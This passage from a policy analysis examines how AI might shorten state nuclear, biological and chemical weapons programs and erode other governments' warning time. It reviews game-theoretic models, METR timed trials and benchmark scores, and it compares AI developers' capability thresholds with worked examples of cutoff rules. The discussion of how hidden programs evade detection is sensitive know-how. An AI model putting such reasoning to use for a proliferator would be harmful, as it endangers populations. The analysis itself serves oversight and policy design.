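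A faster program does not always have this effect. If the loss of power is smaller than the cost of war, the left side is negative and falls further as λ rises, so the observer is even less inclined to attack. Coe and Bas explain that the rival, hoping for a weapon soon, will accept worse terms in the meantime, which makes peace better for the observer.

In many cases the observer does not know which stage the program has reached, and it attacks if no news arrives within a certain time. Coe and Bas simulated what happens when the last stage becomes faster. A small increase in speed may leave the observer's waiting time unchanged, in which case the rival is more likely to get its weapon and war is less likely. A larger increase makes the observer wait less, which makes war more likely and a completed weapon less likely. It also raises the chance of a "mistaken" war, in which the observer attacks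 a program still stuck in the first stage.

They conclude that outside help can leave a proliferator worse off, because its enemy attacks sooner. AI could be this kind of help. But the result assumes that the enemy knows how fast the program can advance. If AI speeds up the work without the enemy knowing, the enemy will wait as long as before and may find out too late. If the enemy overestimates what AI can do, it may attack a program that was years from success. Uncertainty about AI could therefore cause both kinds of error, even if AI's true effect were small.

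*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) argues that the United States did not fight to preserve its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s partly because it expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb than it did. The dissertation chapter suggests that in the 1990s the United States prepared for war over Iraq's suspected programs until inspectors found that they were still rudimentary. Inspectors' reports can defuse such a crisis, so the absence of inspectors from Iran's bombed sites is more dangerous.

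The statistical evidence points the same way, though it is thin. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe studied 219 peacetime cases. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 percent of cases where intelligence estimated that success was less than four years away, and in 1.9 percent of the others. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first group. Even a 6 percent rate across all 219 cases would mean only about 13 attacks, so the difference is based on few events. A government that already wants to attack may also prefer alarming estimates.

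A separate cross-national study, which the Rising Powers Initiative summarizes, found that the risk of attack grows as a state approaches a nuclear weapon and drops sharply once it has one. This suggests that a faster program faces more pressure from others but spends less time in the dangerous period before the weapon is ready, so its total risk of attack could be higher or lower than a slower program's.

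Strikes have also hit officially peaceful programs. An introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten military strikes on nuclear programs, a good number of them against targets under IAEA safeguards. If shorter warning leads governments to act on weaker evidence, they would probably hit more sites like these.

Some military planners already want to revisit the rules for striking first. Under a standard dating to the 19th-century Caroline affair, a state may defend itself in advance only against an imminent threat. Air University's *Re-evaluating Decision Timelines and the 'Imminent Threat' Standard*, a research question proposed by US Air Force staff, calls this standard increasingly inadequate. It argues that latent states can now assemble deliverable weapons in weeks or days, so governments must choose between an unlawful strike and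 a strategic failure.

That argument seems to confuse breakout time with the time needed to build a weapon, which US estimates for Iran have measured in months. If AI shortened weaponization to weeks, the planners' case would be stronger, but a legal standard that allowed strikes on any state able to build a weapon quickly would also allow strikes on many states that never intended to build one.

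### Faster detection and response

AI could also help the governments and inspectors on the other side. In the first example, suppose AI cuts the time to detect from two months to one and the time to decide from three months to two. They would then need seven months instead of nine, and would still have a two-month margin if the state finished in nine.

Detection is the easiest of these to speed up. Allison and Herzog describe commercial satellites that take high-resolution pictures daily, thermal sensors that can reveal heat from a plant, and software that searches trade and shipping records for suspicious purchases. Researchers combining AI with thermal images report early promise, although states deliberately disguise their sites. The organization that monitors for nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, but a test usually comes after the state has built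 its first device, too late to warn of a first weapon.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said in NDTV's *'Nuclear Plants Were Hacked, Working To Prevent It'* that the agency already uses AI in its safeguards work, always supervised by human experts, and that it cannot hire 50 more inspectors each time a new reactor opens. AI may therefore help the IAEA keep pace with a growing industry without helping it notice cheating sooner. The National Academies' webinar notice *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design* lists monitoring nuclear materials and facilities among AI's possible uses, along with the risks of relying on AI in security work.

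AI cannot analyze data that nobody collects. Better software would not have helped the IAEA locate Iran's uranium in 2026, because inspectors could not visit the sites. More alerts also mean more false alarms. A system that wrongly flagged 2 percent of 500 sites each month would produce ten false alarms, and people would have to check every one. That work could delay decisions even if detection were faster.

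The time governments need to decide and act depends mostly on politics. Allies have to agree, and sanctions take time to change a government's behavior. AI could draft the options, but it could not make a reluctant ally vote for them. Governments could save more time without AI by agreeing in advance how they would respond to specific events, such as the expulsion of inspectors. But a response agreed years earlier may not suit the actual case.

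Allison and Herzog doubt that institutions will keep up. Detectors, unlike general AI models, are specialized, underfunded and slow to get approved. The two propose a joint program in which governments, international monitors and technology companies would offer prizes for inspection tools and quickly put promising ones to use. Whether this would be enough depends on how much AI helps proliferators, which they assume in their model.

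Better detection can also make a state more likely to complete a weapon. In the simulations by Coe and Bas, this sometimes happened when poor intelligence improved slightly, because the observer waited longer in the hope of a new report. Once intelligence was reasonably good, further improvements made the observer more likely to catch a program in its last stage and made mistaken wars rarer. Improvements in detection are therefore most useful when they are large enough for governments to rely on.

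### Biological and chemical programs

For biological and chemical weapons, there is little agreed warning time for faster programs to shorten. The formula for the margin still applies, but outsiders rarely know any of the values in it.

Detection may also take longer than the program itself. UN inspectors worked out the details of Iraq's biological program only after the 1991 war. If other states take six years to detect a five-year program, they find it a year after it is finished, before they have even decided how to respond. A faster program would lengthen that delay without changing the outcome.

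AI could still make such programs somewhat harder to find. Suppose the yearly rate of discovery is 0.1, lower than for a nuclear program because there is less to see. A five-year program then has about a 61 percent chance of staying hidden. If AI shortens it by nine months, the chance rises to 65 percent, and if AI shortens it by 27 months, the chance rises to 76 percent. The nine-month cut makes little difference because the program was already likely to stay secret.

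Warning also helps governments that cannot stop a biological or chemical program, because they can prepare for an attack by stocking medicines, protective equipment and, for some agents, vaccines. Even the unusually fast Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to reach emergency authorization. If a government learned of a program a year before its first weapon would otherwise have been ready, and AI saved the program three months, the remaining nine months would be too short to develop and authorize a vaccine at that pace.

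## Measuring acceleration and setting a threshold by it

The more time AI saves a state building these weapons, the less warning other governments would have. Nobody can time the same weapons program with and without AI, so researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as timed tasks, expert judgment, civilian projects or test scores, to estimate the share of time saved. AI developers need estimates too, because several have promised stronger safeguards once a model could seriously help a weapons program.

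### Timed trials

In a timed trial, researchers randomly choose who works with AI, or on which tasks, and compare how long the work takes. This gives an estimate of s, the speed-up of a task in the formula for the share of time saved, but not of p, the share of the program that the task takes up.

The best-known timed trial is from software. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20 percent.

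People who had just done the work were therefore wrong about whether AI had saved them time. A team that made the same error about a year of work would report saving more than two months when AI had added more than two months. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked to predict the result were even further off, expecting average savings of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

The trial used the AI tools of early 2025, and METR reported in February 2026 on a second round with newer ones. Returning developers now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, but both margins of error included zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, and these were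 presumably the tasks where AI helped most.

Recruiting skilled people to work without AI will probably get harder as AI becomes part of ordinary scientific work, and those who agree may be unusual or out of practice. Trials are also imprecise. The first METR trial showed only that AI had made the tasks take between 2 and 39 percent longer. Halving that range would require about four times as many tasks, or roughly a thousand.

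Trials also tend to use short tasks, because researchers cannot pay hundreds of people to work for years. A two-hour task leaves out waiting for parts, disagreements between teams and most of the failures that appear only when people combine their work. A trial can therefore show a speed-up that disappears over a whole project, or miss the time saved by avoiding a bad plan.

Researchers can run trials safely if they choose harmless tasks. Work on an actual weapon would produce hazardous material or plans, and publishing which tasks AI sped up most would help anyone trying to repeat those tasks. Hong and colleagues avoided this by using laboratory tasks that only model the dangerous work. But a harmless task may be easier or harder than the dangerous one it stands in for, and checking how well the two match could require dangerous work.

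Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the AI models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes an exercise in which six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI. The pairs had 16 hours for a defensive task, planning how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than any of the pairs with one.

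Independent experts who graded the plans estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. The teams took 16 hours, or two working days, which is about 36 times as fast as the average estimate. If the graders meant days of work by one person, each two-person team used four, and the speed-up is about 18 times. Only the 16 hours was measured, because no team worked without AI.

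Even a 36-fold speed-up on one task could shorten a whole program only slightly. A five-year program has about 1,300 working days. If it needed one plan of this size, on the critical path, AI would save about 70 days, or 5 percent. If it needed five such plans, one after another, AI would save about 27 percent. The exercise does not show which case is closer to the truth, because it did not measure how long a whole program takes.

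### Expert estimates

Experts can estimate how long each stage of a weapons program would take with AI and without it. This is the only one of these methods that can directly cover a whole program, including stages that nobody could safely test. But it measures experts' beliefs, and the experts who predicted the result of METR's trial got the direction of the effect wrong.

The graders in Anthropic's exercise disagreed less, but their highest estimate was still more than twice their lowest. They were judging finished plans, while experts on a weapons program would have to judge work that nobody has done yet, in a country they may know little about.

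The wording of the question also matters. Suppose an expert thinks that a stage would take 12 to 24 months without AI and 9 to 20 months with it. Subtracting one range from the other gives anything from a saving of 15 months to a loss of eight. But the expert may be quite sure that AI would save about three months in any given country, and be unsure only about which country is meant. It is better to describe one program in detail and ask how long it would take without AI and then with it, changing nothing else. The experts also need to say which stages overlap.

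Before relying on experts, researchers could test them on projects with known results, such as finished drug or software projects, and give less weight to those who badly misjudged how much AI had sped up the work. This would catch general overconfidence, but it might not reveal who understands weapons work.

A survey of experts needs no experiments, but the answers can be hazardous. A stage-by-stage list of where AI saves the most time would show a weapons program where to use it. The organizers could publish only the total time saved and how much the experts disagreed, but outsiders could then not check how the experts had reached the total.

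### Civilian projects

Comparing civilian projects before and after companies adopted AI measures calendar time from start to finish, including the checking, waiting and rework that short trials leave out. The comparison also creates little new hazardous information because the dates are usually public, although a detailed account of how a civilian project resembles a weapons program could be sensitive.

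The main bias is that other things change while companies adopt AI. They buy better equipment, and regulators change their rules. Firms also publicize the projects that went well. The choice of baseline can affect the measured speedup as much as the AI does, as it did for Insilico's drug.

A before-and-after comparison can also miss time that AI saved, if new rules or shortages of skilled workers would have made the later projects take longer without it.

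Civilian evidence also arrives late. A ten-year project that starts with the AI models of 2026 will finish in 2036, when much better models will probably exist, so its results will give an estimate of how much older models helped. Researchers can study the stages that finish sooner, but most of the slow physical work comes later.

### Benchmark scores as stand-ins

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. It shows how often an AI model is right, or how its answers compare with people's, but it does not directly measure time. On one virology test with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while experts averaged 0.221. The model's score is about two and a half times the expert score, but there is no reason to think the model makes a virologist two and a half times faster.

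Some benchmarks include a time limit. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 and 57 skilled people analyzed data on RNA sequences and designed better ones. The people had up to two or three hours, and the model had two hours of computing with its tools. The model did better than 90 percent of the people at predicting how the sequences would perform. The test compares the quality of work done in a similar time, but estimating a speed-up requires comparing the time needed for work of similar quality. Anthropic treats the test as a necessary but insufficient sign that a model can design new biological sequences.

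Scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with ability. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below an earlier model's 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps that earned points, rather than to reduced ability.

A test can also become too easy. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research no longer distinguish between its strongest models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog summary of the company's risk assessment. Once a model scores near the maximum, a benchmark cannot show whether the next model would save a program a month or a year.

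Benchmarks are cheap, and developers can repeat them for every model, unlike trials or surveys. Developers can keep the questions private and use harmless tasks as stand-ins, since dangerous tasks make the model write dangerous answers that must then be kept secure. Low scores are probably more informative than high ones. A model that cannot do the desk work even in a test is unlikely to save a program much time, but one with excellent scores may still save very little if that work is not on the critical path.

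### Anthropic's threshold for state programs

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or reconsider release. Anthropic describes such promises as "if-then" commitments. Developers could include the acceleration of weapons programs in these thresholds if they wanted to treat it as a danger in itself.

Anthropic briefly had a threshold based partly on acceleration. In March 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* added CBRN-4, a threshold for substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy's three examples of substantial help were designing novel weapons, "substantially accelerating existing processes" and dramatically lowering technical barriers. Anthropic did not specify how much acceleration would be substantial.

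An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May, defined CBRN-4 in more detail, as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This definition did not mention time, so a model that let an already excellent team finish in half the time would not clearly have met it. Nor would a model that sped up nuclear work, although the threshold's name covered nuclear weapons.

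Time did appear in the lower threshold, CBRN-3, which concerned people with a basic technical background. To assess it, Anthropic imagined attackers with funding and up to a year to spend, and asked what they could achieve with the model compared with the online resources of 2023. The year was a fixed limit, so a model that cut a successful attempt from eleven months to three would have made no difference on this measure.

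In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced CBRN-4 with a threshold, which the company also calls CB-2, for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic revised this threshold again in May. The table shows how the threshold for capable teams changed.

| In effect from | What the model must be able to do | Acceleration | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
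| March 2025 | substantially help moderately resourced state programs | named as an example, without a number | covered |
| February 2026 | significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, with weapons far more damaging than Covid-19 | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| May 2026 | replace the scarce experts needed for novel chemical or biological weapons | not mentioned | not mentioned |

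By July 2026, a model met the CB-2 threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) only if a well-resourced team could use it to do work for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. That work ranged from designing a novel agent to deploying it, and the possible harm had to be at least comparable to that of Covid-19. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, far less than many states could provide.

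A definition based on scarce experts covers a case that a definition based on time would miss, because a program without the right specialist might never finish. But a model could save years for a state that already has its specialists without coming any closer to CB-2. The word "novel" in CB-2 excludes more cases, since Bajema and Zarka expect weapons programs to prefer proven methods. A lower threshold, CB-1, covers known chemical and biological weapons, but it concerns people with basic technical backgrounds.

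### Nuclear weapons after the rewrite

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 rewrite of the policy removed nuclear and radiological risks without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The need for fissile material would be one reason to think so, at least for a first program or a terrorist group. It is a weaker reason for a latent state that already has the material, and such a state's weapon could still be catastrophic.

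Nuclear work may still fall under a different Anthropic threshold, which covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the research of large, top-tier teams in fields that could threaten international security. Anthropic lists weapons development among those fields. For now, however, it evaluates only AI research under this threshold, because AI research is easier to assess and could speed up all the other threats. AI that halved the time Iran or another latent state needed for weaponization would therefore not trigger any test in the current policy.

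### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also defines its weapons thresholds by skill. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, AI reaches the "High" threshold if it helps people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats, and the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or completes the whole process without human help. Neither threshold includes a measure of time. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a group of research topics that have no thresholds.

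Google DeepMind kept nuclear weapons in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help to actors with low to medium resources if that help increases expected harm in a set of reference scenarios. Speeding up a weapons program could therefore meet the threshold, but the threshold does not specify an amount of time. Many state programs would also have too many resources to be covered.

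The three companies therefore mostly ask who could get a weapon with AI, or what kind, rather than how soon. This makes sense if the main worry is a terrorist group that could not succeed without help. It fits poorly with the concern of diplomats, who need time to stop a state that would probably succeed without AI.

### What Anthropic found in Mythos 5

Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Anthropic wrote that the model, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called this judgment much less clear than for previous models.

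The two statements are compatible because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. Reviewers said Mythos 5 made expert research faster and broader, but they also found that it made optimistic plans it later had to retract, gave inconsistent estimates in different sessions, and was weak at generating new ideas. In a separate exercise, five teams used it to write plans for catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps.

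Anthropic's judgment would have been harder to defend under the March 2025 threshold. Substantial help to a moderately resourced state program is close to significant uplift for well-resourced threat actors, and faster expert research is close to acceleration. But that threshold's definition still required the skills of a world-class team, so Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion.

The May 2026 revision took effect two weeks before Anthropic published the June assessment. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, quotes the system card for an earlier model in its *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In that card, Anthropic called the change a clarification and wrote that its past arguments would also work under the new wording. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic made this judgment alone and that outside reviewers might disagree. The revision made the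 requirement about expertise more specific, but it also lowered the required harm from far beyond Covid-19 to comparable with it, so it was not simply a loosening.

Outside checks on such judgments are limited. Anthropic again concluded that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had not crossed CB-2. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on the model, emphasizes that this conclusion depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. According to MCNAIR, Anthropic assessed whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. If that is right, Anthropic collects evidence about speed even though its threshold does not use it.

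Anthropic considered the crop exercise, for example, the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single evaluation, but the graders' estimate of the time saved did not count on its own, because no threshold specifies how many days AI may save.

### Thresholds for AI research

Developers do use time to set thresholds for AI research itself. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set one threshold at two years of average progress in a single year. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train the best models, adjusted for better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of such growth in one year would be about 1,000-fold.

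By July 2026, Anthropic's threshold required progress to be twice as fast as both the pace it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest extended pace it had seen without such help. It also had to be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, and the trend had to point toward further acceleration. A model could also cross the threshold by replacing all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

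The most severe threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes a criterion based on elapsed time. It would be met if AI produced a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

These criteria can be expressed as a share of time saved. Doubling the rate of progress halves the time for a given advance, a saving of 50 percent, and OpenAI's criterion is a saving of 80 percent. In a ten-year weapons program, those savings would be five years and eight years. Most of the estimates for weapons programs in earlier sections are far smaller, so a threshold this high would rarely be met.

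Developers can use time in these thresholds because they run the research themselves, keep records of it and release a new generation of models every few months. The time a state needs to build a weapon is harder to measure. States have run fewer than two dozen known nuclear weapons programs since the 1940s, under very different conditions, and most kept their schedules secret.

Even with these advantages, Anthropic conceded by July 2026 that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In April, Anthropic (2026) had explained that the threshold referred to a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. Readers of the February version could have confused the two. Researchers can do twice as much work without making progress twice as fast. The software studies that found many more commits but few more releases point to the same difference.

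In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made AI research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles kept the overall pace the same as before. The company is looking for self-reinforcing progress, which a constant pace does not show. The question of whether such a case should count would also arise for weapons programs.

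For a weapons program, the two comparisons give different answers. Suppose a certain kind of program used to take eight years, export controls raised this to ten, and AI brings it back to eight. The program takes as long as it did in the past, but 20 percent less time than it would now take without AI. Governments planning their response need to know that the program takes eight years, while someone judging whether the AI model did harm needs to know that it removed the two years export controls had added.

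Anthropic also commits to more outside scrutiny for AI research than for weapons. Its policy requires an external review of a heavily redacted risk report if a model has crossed the AI research threshold, but not if it has crossed only CB-2. METR (2026) has already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report.

### Three rules for one invented program

A developer or government that wanted a threshold for how much AI speeds up a weapons program could set it at the point where AI saves a fixed share of the program's duration, saves a fixed number of months, or reduces the warning margin to zero. The cutoffs below are 25 percent, 12 months and zero, and they are as arbitrary as the example program.

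Without AI, the hypothetical program takes 72 months. After 56 months the state takes a step that others cannot miss, such as expelling inspectors, and it finishes the weapon 16 months later. Other governments need 10 months to decide and act, so the warning margin is 6 months. The table shows what happens if AI saves time before the visible step, after it, or both.

| Time AI saves | Share of duration (25% or more) | Months saved (12 or more) | Warning margin (zero or less) |
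|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months after the step | 10%: not crossed | 7: not crossed | −1 month: crossed |
| 15 months before the step | 21%: not crossed | 15: crossed | 6 months: not crossed |
| 20 months before the step | 28%: crossed | 20: crossed | 6 months: not crossed |
| 12 months before and 6 after | 25%: crossed | 18: crossed | 0 months: crossed |

The smallest saving, seven months, reduces the margin most. It is a tenth of the program and would not count under a rule based on duration or on months, yet the weapon is ready before other governments can stop it. Saving 20 months before the visible step leaves the margin unchanged. The other two rules count that saving, with good reason, because the state gets its weapon almost two years sooner and is more likely to keep its work hidden until the visible step.

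A 50 percent cutoff, taken from Anthropic's threshold for AI research, would require AI to save 36 months. None of the four cases would reach it, although two eliminate the margin.

The rule based on duration also depends on when the clock starts. A saving of seven months is 10 percent of the whole program but 44 percent of the 16 months that remain after the visible step. The rule has to specify which of these periods it uses, or the same saving could fall on either side of the cutoff.

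A rule based on months avoids that ambiguity, and officials could understand it easily. But it ignores the length of the program, and it is sensitive to errors of the size that METR found. If AI affects 30 months of work on the critical path, the 39-point gap between what developers felt and what METR measured amounts to almost 12 months, which could move an estimate from no saving to the cutoff.

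The margin is closest to what diplomats care about, but an AI developer is in the worst position to calculate it, because the developer would have to know how quickly foreign intelligence services detect a program and how long allies take to agree. Those times can also change without any change in the AI. If other governments needed 16 months to respond instead of ten, the margin in the example would be zero even without AI. If they had agreed on a response in advance and needed only eight, AI that saved the state seven months would still leave them one month. A margin rule therefore has to depend on whether AI removed a margin that would otherwise have existed.

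Another objection to the margin rule is that many states can use the same AI model. Some latent state may always have a margin of only a month, so a model that saved any program a month would cross the threshold. The rule would then apply to almost every capable model. Choosing a few reference programs in advance, as Google DeepMind does with its harm scenarios, would avoid this. But the threshold would depend on who chose the programs, and a government might not want to reveal which states it had in mind.

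Developers and governments could divide the work. A developer can measure how much a model speeds up harmless stand-in tasks, because it has the model and can pay for trials. A government can combine those results with secret estimates of how long a weapons program would take and how quickly the government could respond. Neither would have to give the other its most sensitive information, but the developer would have to accept a verdict it could not check. The government would also have to repeat the calculation for each major model, and the trials may take longer than the developer waits before releasing the next one.
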